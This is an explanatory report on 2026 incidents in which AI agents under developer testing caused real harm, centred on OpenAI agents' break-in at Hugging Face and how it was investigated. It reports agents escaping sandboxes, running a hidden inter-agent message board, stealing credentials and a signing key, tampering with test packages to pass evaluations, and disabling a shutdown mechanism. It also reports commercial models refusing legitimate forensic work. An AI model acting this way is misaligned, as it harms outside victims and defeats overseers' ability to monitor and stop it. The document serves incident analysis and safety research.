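# When AI agents cause harm during a developer's own tests, and how the incidents are investigated

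## What these incidents are and what records an agent leaves

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it can act over many steps instead of answering once. Before customers use these agents, developers run them in enormous numbers for training, testing and their own engineering work. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that agents in such runs had taken harmful actions well outside their assigned tasks. In most cases, an agent working on a hacking exercise left the exercise and broke into a real organisation's computers. Investigators then had to work out what had happened, mostly from files that the developer itself keeps.

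### Which events count

In each of these incidents, an agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for while its developer, or a tester working with the developer, is training it, evaluating it or using it internally. This class is narrower than the usual "AI incident". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definition, which covers any event where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. Some of the 2026 cases are strictly hazards, because the attempted attack failed. This report includes them, since investigators can learn nearly as much about an agent from a failed break-in as from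 a successful one.

Staged tests fall outside this class. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls experimental scenarios in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, but the user was not a real person. Misuse by customers is also excluded because someone asked for the harm, as when a criminal has an agent write phishing emails. The same goes for prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data from the system.

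The phrase "nobody asked for" in the definition is awkward to apply because most of the cases arose in tests that instructed the agent to attack something. These were capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which the agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, to prove that it got in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the agent was incorrectly told that it had no internet access and was given no limit on where it could look for the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, did name the networks that were in bounds and several systems that were not. But it left internet access on without telling the agents how they could use it, as OpenAI reported in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026).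 So in several cases the agent crossed a limit that the testers intended but had not fully written down. These events still count as incidents because the victims had not agreed to any of this. Investigators have to determine how much of the fault lies with the model and how much with the test.

### How a run works

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (Ezell and colleagues call it scaffolding), gives the model a task. The model writes some reasoning and a command, and the harness executes the command and returns the output. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or time runs out. One attempt from start to stop is called a run. At the end, a scorer, usually another program, decides whether the run passed. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the scorer checks the flag.

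Agent runs can be so long and so numerous that nobody reads along as they happen. According to Anthropic's later alignment assessment of its incidents, the runs behind them each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one included nearly 1,900 separate actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the experiments that led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, launched tens of thousands of agents.

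The commands take effect inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) describes containers that gave agents a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer, under network rules that varied by task. Because some tasks need extra software, agents could fetch packages from an internal store, which turned out to be their main way out of the sandbox.

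Testers also switch safeguards off for cyber tests. A publicly released model runs behind classifiers, programs that detect dangerous cyber activity and block it. With the classifiers on, a low score might only mean that they worked, and the developer needs to know what the model can do without them to decide how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI and Anthropic both give this reason. Anthropic's tested models did keep their ordinary safety training. The reasoning is sound, but switching the classifiers off leaves the sandbox as nearly the only barrier between the agent and people outside the test. After its incidents, Anthropic called the practice "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

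### What a run leaves behind

The main record is the transcript, which contains the agent's messages, its tool calls and the output of each call. It also includes the chain of thought, if the developer keeps it. This is the text a model writes to work through a task before it acts or answers. The developer normally holds the transcript, but when an outside partner runs the test, the partner may be the one monitoring it. OpenAI learned of two of its incidents only when AISI and Irregular, a security-testing start-up, told it.

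Developers rarely let a model's raw chain of thought leave the company. When OpenAI (2024) published the system card, or safety report, for its o1 models, ChatGPT users could see only a summary of the chain of thought. METR's investigators went to OpenAI's premises to read about 1,300 transcripts containing the raw text. It is an open question whether that text faithfully reflects what drives the model's behavior.

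Network and server logs record connections, requests and logins. The developer has the logs of its sandbox and internal systems, and the victim has the logs of the machines the agent got into. The victim's logs are especially valuable because the developer does not control them, but they contain no information about the model that produced the requests. Hugging Face suspected early on that its intruder was an AI agent, but whose agent it was became clear only after the company exchanged findings with OpenAI.

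The training history covers the data, practice tasks and rewards that shaped the model, along with the change logs between versions. The model internals are the weights and the activations computed from them as the model runs. For the models in these cases, outsiders can see the training history or the internals only if the developer lets them. In 2024 OpenAI described activations as "large blocks of illegible numbers" from which researchers could extract only simple concepts. Nobody has to save the activations during an incident, because anyone with the same weights and the exact transcript can recompute them later.

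These records survive only if somebody decided to keep them. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Test transcripts tend to be more likely to survive. Anthropic generally stores them, which made it possible to review 141,006 old runs in July 2026. Public databases of AI incidents are little help because they rely on news stories and voluntary reports and do not systematically collect logs.

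### What an investigation has to answer

An investigator wants to know what happened, why, and how likely it is to happen again. METR has proposed a more detailed list of questions, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out. They cover which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether the agent deceived anyone, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They also cover whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

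Investigators can answer the first question from the transcript and the logs, checking each against the other. The second question is harder. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (training, standing instructions, harness code), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent came across) and cognitive errors, which are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or execute. The last term does not imply a human-like mind. They also match records to causes, using user prompts and the web pages an agent read for contextual factors, and change logs for system factors. The agent's chain of thought and actions are relevant to all three categories, so they are the records to ask for first.

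*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post, instead calls an action a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. The deletion looks the same whether the model was trying to make a program run faster or to escape monitoring, but the two cases need different responses. In the first, a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. In the second, the model will look for a way round the filter, so the developer needs something much more expensive.

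The post then lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later found a more benign explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but they stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. Such cases are a good reason to be cautious about inferring a motive from an action. However, the list was compiled to make this point, so it doesn't show how often the benign explanation is right.

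Investigators cannot tell from one incident how often the behavior occurs. To estimate that, they need either a large set of past runs in which to count similar incidents, or a way to put the same model back in the same situation many times. Recreating the situation requires at least the message history and a snapshot of the file system. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, which will not respond the same way twice.

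### An early case: o1 and the broken container

A small incident from September 2024 shows what each kind of record contributes to an investigation. The model involved is now several generations old, and no one outside the developer was harmed.

In a test, OpenAI gave a capture-the-flag challenge to a version of o1-preview that had not had its final safety training. The target was supposed to run in a container, a walled-off software environment on a larger host machine, but a bug stopped it from starting. This made the task impossible to solve by any permitted route. The agent failed to connect, treated the failure as a network fault and scanned the test network. A second mistake in the set-up let it reach the controls for the containers on the host. It used them to find the broken target and tried briefly to repair it. When that failed, it started a new copy with an altered start-up command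 that exposed the flag, and read the flag from the logs. OpenAI did not depend on the container for security, and the outer defences held.

The transcript shows what happened, step by step, and the host's logs could confirm that a second copy started. An investigator would need the infrastructure records to learn why the target was down and why the agent could reach the controls. OpenAI called the agent's behaviour benign, the sort of troubleshooting it expects of a model, but also saw elements of power seeking in it, because the model acquired more resources when its goal was blocked and used them in an unexpected way. Both readings fit the commands, so an investigator would want the chain of thought, and probably the training history as well, to choose between them.

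OpenAI wrote that better reasoning had made reward hacking more common, but gave no rate. Reward hacking means passing a test by a route the designers did not intend. According to a footnote in the system card, most of the solutions that o1-preview and its smaller sibling o1-mini found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. These models therefore normally passed by avoiding the intended problem, and the container episode stands out mainly for how far the agent strayed from it. To measure a rate, OpenAI would have had to break the container on purpose and run the test many times.

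### The main cases of 2026

By 24 October 2026 the public list had grown to about a dozen cases, several of them known mainly from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Some of the cases are linked through Irregular, which ran the test environments behind the break-ins involving Google, Meta and Anthropic and behind one involving OpenAI. Irregular's spokesperson traced Meta's case to the same environment fault that Anthropic had already disclosed. Hugging Face is the only victim on the list known to have raised the alarm itself. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

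| When (2026) | Developer | Harm | Who noticed first | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | Break-in at outside parties' systems | Anthropic, searching old transcripts in August | Anthropic |
| From April | Anthropic | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic, searching old transcripts in July | Anthropic |
| May | Google | Break-ins at three companies | Unclear; Google confirmed them after a Wall Street Journal inquiry | Associated Press |
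| 28 May and 9 June | Unconfirmed, possibly OpenAI | Failed attempts on a Canadian government archive site | Transluce, a research lab | Associated Press |
| 18 June | OpenAI | Intrusion into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | Unclear; Australia's prime minister made it public | Associated Press |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 18 July | Anthropic | False tip to Philadelphia police about a homicide | Unclear; Anthropic disclosed it in October | Associated Press |
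| 25–28 July | OpenAI | Unsanctioned use of real accounts and services during a test | AISI | OpenAI |
| Summer | Anthropic | Fake identities used to press a software maintainer to accept malware | AISI | Associated Press, Anthropic |
| Reported 29 July | OpenAI | Break-in at a real website that shared a fictional target's name | Irregular | OpenAI |
| Disclosed 5 August | Meta | Break-in at a company | Unclear | Associated Press |
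| Disclosed 25 September | OpenAI | Unexpected activity on US government websites | OpenAI, in a review of its agents' behaviour | Associated Press |
| Disclosed 25 September | Apparently OpenAI | Failed attempt on a US Education Department site | Transluce | Associated Press |

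## The developer's own reconstruction: OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend in July 2026. The longest account of how it happened is OpenAI's own 38-page technical report, published on 26 August, which ends with a table of events timed to the minute. OpenAI published a shorter companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day.

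An outsider could not have written most of this reconstruction because, besides the transcripts and sandbox logs, OpenAI has the stored contents of the server through which the agents escaped and records of what its staff decided and when. OpenAI also has more to lose from the findings than anyone else.

### Notes in the package store

The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. The internal package store was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Agents often had no direct internet access, but Artifactory did, so that it could fetch packages. Many agents shared a single login that let them leave files there.

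On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task with links to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access and could not open them, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for another way to get the files and tried to make Artifactory fetch them. This failed, but the attempt left a file in the store. Four days later another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach, and it left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May other agents probing the store had found such notes and were adding their own. This was the first message board, which the agents built using the login OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw.

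On 26 May, agents made Artifactory send requests to the internet for them, which the first agent had failed to do. They did this partly by using information from the board. Other agents got out to the internet the same day through WebCache, a service that gives some tasks controlled access to web pages. They found six Hugging Face tokens (access keys used in place of a password) that users had exposed publicly, and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small program there to relay their web traffic.

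OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in, and that it came from an unrelated research workload. That may be right, but it means OpenAI's agents were writing to Hugging Face with other people's credentials more than six weeks before the attack that Hugging Face noticed.

### Administrator access, an outage and a restart

On 11 June, OpenAI began training the internal research model that later drove most of the attack. The date comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's reconstruction from the video of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August. It describes the model as experimental and "highly persistent". The message board was already running when training began, so OpenAI trained the model while agents could message one another and reach the internet, neither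 of which it had intended.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed logins. They used it to turn the ordinary shared login into an administrator's, and created two administrator accounts within the hour. By 29 June they were running their own commands on the server. They posted commands, results and credentials on the board for other agents to use. This continued until late on 4 July, when the volume of agent activity took Artifactory down.

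OpenAI's incident responders investigated on 5 July. They found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and add-ons that could run commands, all signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July. Over those two days OpenAI also removed the shared login from new research workloads, blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights, and reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect.

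According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public bug tracker on the internet. By that afternoon, agents had a new message board, with messages written into folder names instead of files.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

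On 9 July, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. The second tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it bypassed them through Artifactory.

Agents also gained two footholds outside OpenAI that day. One was a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, where the customer was running a related benchmark called CyberGym. An agent took over the application, but not Modal's own platform, and agents used the application as a base for later attacks. The other was a user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls only Organization 1. An agent found the login in a public archive of leaked text, and agents began storing credentials and attack files in the account.

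The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tests. Their reason for wanting it has to be established from the transcripts, and METR's explanation differs somewhat from OpenAI's first one. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The credentials gave the agents only the rights of ordinary users, but those rights include uploading datasets, which Hugging Face's servers then open.

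Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make the Hugging Face server processing it return the server's secret settings. This worked at 04:38, and 26 minutes later live credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems were on the message board. At 16:07 an agent used a different flaw to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. That evening an agent built a tool for sending commands to compromised servers, and more of them began to respond.

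OpenAI calculates that the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one server to having administrator or machine-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). On 12 July they collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging system, and downloaded a private CyberGym dataset. Overnight they joined Hugging Face's private company network from the machine on Modal and copied source code over that network. On 13 July an agent modified one of the private repositories and opened a draft request to merge its change. The request did not lead to a merge or a release.

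Hugging Face's own security team detected the intrusion and stopped it, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement. Hugging Face's reconstruction dates the last 1,130 of roughly 17,600 actions to 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. At that point, OpenAI did not know that anything had happened.

### What the agents reached

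According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 production workers, the live servers that process datasets for visitors to the site. Agents gained complete control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, though the detailed narrative describes this more narrowly, as read-only access to a list of the cluster's contents. In another cluster, an agent started a program with access to the host machine's files, which allowed the agents to make changes as well as read data.

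The damage to Hugging Face's customers seems to have been small. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the two benchmarks. However, one agent encrypted a 16-megabyte private benchmark archive, split it into five pieces and uploaded them to a public dataset.

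The internal research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, also took part. It was running in the same tests without its classifiers and with reduced safeguards. One GPT-5.6 agent reproduced the technique for running commands and used it on another Hugging Face server, where Hugging Face's permissions stopped it from going further. Another GPT-5.6 agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI therefore cannot explain the whole incident by the peculiarities of a prototype that it never meant to release.

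On 28 July OpenAI reported that during the incident the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four user accounts on four other companies' services. They used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage, and only read data in the other two.

### Three warnings that did not stop the tests

The technical report contains three occasions on which OpenAI staff saw part of the problem before any agent had run code at Hugging Face.

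Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also found cases of agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI has not named the team or said whether the team told the security staff. This was the mildest of the warnings, since agents were then mostly asking each other for missing files, but acting on it could have helped for the longest time. If Willison's date for the start of training is right, OpenAI had about two weeks to close the board before the model that led the attack encountered it.

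The response to the 27 June warning is much harder to excuse. A monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network for machines to connect to. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory both as an improvised message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Two weeks later, agents used much the same method against Hugging Face.

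OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One possible reason is that an agent in a hacking test is supposed to scan and attack things, so its traffic looks alarming even when nothing is wrong. But the responders had already established that this agent activity ran through a shared server outside the exercise. Agents had held administrator rights on that server since the previous evening and kept them for another week.

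The outage of 4 July was the third chance. By then responders had evidence of a full takeover, and they treated it as a security breach, with patches, new credentials and a notice to the vendor. That is a sensible response to a break-in by a person, but this one came from a test that OpenAI was about to restart with the same benchmark and the same kind of model. Closing one hole did little to stop a program that would spend days looking for another.

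According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at this point that the message board existed, or did not understand the significance of the communication between agents. Their on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests had connected these findings.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but its companion post of the same day used "should have", which implies more blame. Given the alert of 27 June, "should have" is the better wording. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled these signals, and it has since rewritten its rules on who must be told and who can stop a run.

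### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

Agents also attacked OpenAI. The company treats these attacks as separate because they did not help the agents get into Hugging Face, but it discovered the Hugging Face break-in because of them.

On 9 July an agent began tampering with the copies of test software that Artifactory kept, replacing a trusted CyberGym package with a version it controlled. If OpenAI's systems had started the agent's target from that package, the agent could have commanded the target directly and passed the test. OpenAI confirmed the swap but found no evidence that any machine ran the planted version. On 13 July agents took over the rebuilt Artifactory through another previously unknown flaw and stole the key that the server uses to sign logins. With that key they could create new administrator credentials whenever they wanted.

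OpenAI did not notice for six days. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July its monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts belonging to Artifactory. The event table makes uncomfortable reading from there on, because much of the worst damage to OpenAI came after the alert:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
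| 15:59 | An agent breaks out of its container and takes control of the machine underneath |
| 16:35 | Agents, now administrators of the cluster, start a program with access to a copied disk |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:34 | An agent captures the flag in its assigned challenge |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

So the agents had another five and a half hours. The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report whether any agent used them. Agents also created network entry points that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the public internet.

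One of the day's intrusions was made by a different model, an internal one from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming flagship, but with different later training. In a separate run, its agents found the stolen signing key and code for forging logins, which earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to make themselves administrators. Shutting down the model responsible for an incident is therefore not enough if other models can still access the tools it left behind.

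### How OpenAI connected the two incidents

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July, before the company knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe.

The alert on 19 July did not change this at first, since it concerned OpenAI's own servers and nothing pointed to Hugging Face. While tracing how the agents had obtained the signing key, OpenAI's security team came across a file at Organization 1 that led them to the account that agents had been using for storage. The team preserved the account's contents and on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among the files.

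They contacted Hugging Face to have these credentials replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them, because its own investigators had identified them as taken in the attack. It added that its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

A credential is a long random string, so two separate lists will not share one by accident. But a match shows only that the same credential was in both places. The agents had collected some of their Hugging Face credentials from public pages, where any other intruder could also have found them, and OpenAI has not said whether the two matching credentials came from such pages. The company concludes from the match only that the two investigations were possibly about the same incident. The server name and the storage account are much stronger evidence that they were.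 An unrelated attacker is unlikely to have left traces of a server inside OpenAI's research network and also used the same account to store its files. OpenAI could then check the connection against its agents' own commands.

The method worked largely because of luck. Nine days after an agent first ran code at Hugging Face, OpenAI still had no alert about that attack. It found the evidence through the agents' attack on OpenAI itself, and only because someone asked for a routine replacement of credentials. The match also depended on Hugging Face having noticed the intrusion and kept records to compare. A developer could not make this kind of match if the victims noticed nothing, as in Anthropic's incidents.

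### Containment

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six programs agents had started on the cluster, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created. They also rebuilt the compromised cluster. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company and cut off outbound network access for the research sandboxes. It eventually removed Artifactory from that environment.

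Dealing with the model took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported internally that it had shut down every workload using the model's family and locked the weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the internal research model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found one more version from the same family still running with little traffic and shut that down too. This suggests that a large developer may not know where every copy of a model is running.

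OpenAI moved the weights into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It did not announce that it had deleted the weights, so investigators may still be able to rerun the incident with the same model.

In the August companion post, OpenAI wrote that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold.

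### How far to trust the account

Outside sources support parts of OpenAI's account. Hugging Face's logs cover what the agents did on its servers. JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws in Artifactory, as Willison (2026) noted in July, which is consistent with the claim that agents had found unknown weaknesses there. Modal confirmed that its platform had not been compromised. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents did in both companies' networks. However, CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, and OpenAI does not separate CrowdStrike's findings from its own.

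METR's investigators did not check the rest, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. METR states that its team had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside the assignment. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sighting in May and the events of 19 July. The review also excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after the Hugging Face attack.

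There is still decent reason to believe OpenAI's account, because it includes facts that make the company look bad. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had found the message board on 27 June and let the test continue, and that its agents had read credentials for its monitoring tool. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* made these admissions its main story. Possible omissions are harder to dismiss. The same article reports that the Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. That gives OpenAI good reason to avoid publishing anything prosecutors could show to be false, and equally good reason to say no more than it must about who knew what.

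OpenAI's earlier statements suggest how much the choice of facts can affect a reader's understanding. When OpenAI first described the incident on 21 July, it wrote that the tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Both statements are defensible, but a reader would not have guessed that agents had taken over the package store three weeks earlier. Nor would a reader have guessed that the internal discovery concerned OpenAI's own servers, and that OpenAI learned of the intrusion at Hugging Face only when Hugging Face replied. OpenAI also did not mention a message board.

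More details came out in stages, partly under pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave no details when reporters questioned him on 23 July, though the company promised a technical report after its review. Two days later Hugging Face's chief executive publicly asked for the details of the hack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. When Hugging Face released its own reconstruction, Fortune (2026) compared its 23 printed pages with the seven bullet points OpenAI had added to its July post. The Black Hat talk in August disclosed the message board and the outage. Willison's timeline of that talk doesn't include the team that saw the board in May or the alert of 27 June. Both became public only with the final report.

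Some of the changes between versions probably correct early statements that were wrong or incomplete because OpenAI was still investigating, and aren't signs of concealment. In July OpenAI called the leading model "pre-release", and a week later it explained that it had never planned to release the model. The Black Hat version dates the agents' first file in Artifactory to 8 May, but the table in the final report lists one from 20 April, which OpenAI describes as the earliest confirmed that year. A search further back could find an earlier one.

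The table also has a gap between 09:16 on 13 July and the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, although OpenAI writes in the companion post that agents were attacking its internal networks from the 13th to the 19th. The table covers only key events, so perhaps nothing important happened on the days between, but outsiders cannot tell.

OpenAI says it found "no evidence" that the May activity was linked to the July break-in, or that any machine ran the planted test package. These findings are only as reliable as the search behind them, and agents had held administrator rights over one of the servers that investigators needed to search. OpenAI has not described in detail how it ruled out either possibility.

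OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and messages between agents. That interpretation fits badly with its own chronology. Agents began using Artifactory as a message board during ordinary training in May. OpenAI wiped that board, and agents built another within a day or so of the restart in July. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The attack on Hugging Face may have needed an unusual combination of circumstances, but most of them had been present for weeks, and according to OpenAI's chronology its staff had seen several of them.

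## Evidence from outside the lab: server logs and public traces

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. By then, it had recovered more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and worked out how the intruder had got in, but it still did not know whose agent was responsible.

Since then, several groups of researchers have tried to identify the developer behind an incident without the developer's help, by searching for traces that agents left on public wikis, in web archives and on website-scanning services. OpenAI has confirmed some of their findings, but other attributions are based on little more than a resemblance to earlier cases.

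### How Hugging Face recovered the attacker's actions

The most useful logs came from outside Hugging Face's own systems, from an application at Modal that the agents had taken over and used to launch their attack. Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while trying to stop the intrusion. These logs are the basis of the company's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. According to extracts in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company matched the log entries to commands and to answers submitted to the test, then compared them with records from its own dataset servers and its API, the interface that other programs use.

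Hugging Face could therefore read what the agents did on their side, including preparations and dead ends, as well as the requests that reached its own machines. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an animated replay of the attack, reports a total of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. This total includes only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, so the true number may be higher.

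The agents had compressed, split up and encrypted much of their traffic. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest only after reproducing the attacker's encryption key. They needed the full list to know which credentials to replace.

Hugging Face used language models to analyze the 17,600 actions because reading them by hand would have taken too long. It first tried commercial models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. They refused because the work involved submitting real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), on its own servers. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days and avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company.

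GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the encrypted material. Investigators could check what it deciphered against Hugging Face's own logs when an action involved the company's servers. They had less evidence to check it against when an action took place only on the machine at Modal.

Hugging Face also brought in outside forensic specialists, whom it did not name, and reported the attack to law enforcement. After the timeline came out, Noze noted that independent forensic confirmation was still missing. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* (2026) partly fills that gap. The security company studied more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories, so it did not need private logs from either company.

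The later timeline also indicates that Hugging Face's defences worked less well than they first appeared to. On 16 July the company wrote that its AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the compromise by connecting several signals. According to noze's account of the timeline, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing raised their priority or connected them in time. Both statements can be true if the monitoring connected the signals late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

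### What the logs showed about the attacker

Noze gives the number of recovered actions for each day:

| Day (UTC) | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up channels for commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Quiet reconnaissance, including searches about itself |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials, the company network and source code |
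| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

Most of these actions achieved nothing. The attacker switched channels when Hugging Face blocked one, and kept returning to earlier leads. It sent its commands and files through public services, including text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself, and never set up its own server. A filter that blocks disreputable addresses would therefore have let them through.

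The pattern of activity makes a good case that the attacker was an AI agent, though Hugging Face has not set out a formal test for recognising one. On 11 July the attacker averaged one action every 11 seconds for a whole day, which a person cannot keep up. A script can, but it repeats a fixed procedure, and this attacker kept changing its approach in response to what it found. The company also thought it recognised the software around the model as a harness built for security research. A team of people with good tools might have produced some of this, though probably not all of it.

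None of this evidence identified the developer. A command looks the same whichever model wrote it, the traffic came from Modal and public services, and the attacker was using other people's credentials. On 16 July, Hugging Face had two possible explanations. Someone had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model without any. Neither included the actual cause, a developer's own test.

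Hugging Face's investigators also found the name of OpenAI's package server, but people outside a company may not recognize the names of its internal servers.

It was also hard to tell from the logs how many attackers there were. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent", in the singular, and was struck that it rebuilt its tools and found its channels again every time, although each of its short-lived environments started from scratch. A simpler explanation, given the message board, is that many agents were sharing their tools. Hugging Face would have seen much the same activity from one agent with a good memory as from many agents leaving notes for each other. The difference matters to the developer because cutting off communication between agents would stop the group but not a single agent.

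Intentions are even harder to infer from a log. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had separated real damage from "decoy activity", which implies that the attacker was trying to mislead investigators. Eleven days later, it described the same sort of activity as noise from thousands of failed attempts. The later description is more cautious, and it fits an agent that tries everything.

Hugging Face also inferred a motive, and Schneier quotes its belief that the whole intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". The inference is reasonable and the logs support it, since the five customer datasets that the agents opened held solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges. But Hugging Face did not draw it from the logs alone. It offered no motive on 16 July, and did so only after OpenAI had told the public about the test.

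### Where the two companies' accounts differ

The first action Hugging Face recovered dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI places an agent on the public internet about 26 hours earlier, at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. These times do not conflict, because they refer to different events. At the earlier time, the agent was reading a public bug tracker, which would leave no trace at Hugging Face or on the machine at Modal. Only OpenAI and whoever ran the bug tracker could have had a record of it.

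Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, also dates the start of the attack to 8 July, but for a different reason. He writes "Thursday 8th", although that Thursday was the 9th. He may have made a mistake, or he may have converted the time to California's, since 02:28 UTC on 9 July was 19:28 on 8 July there.

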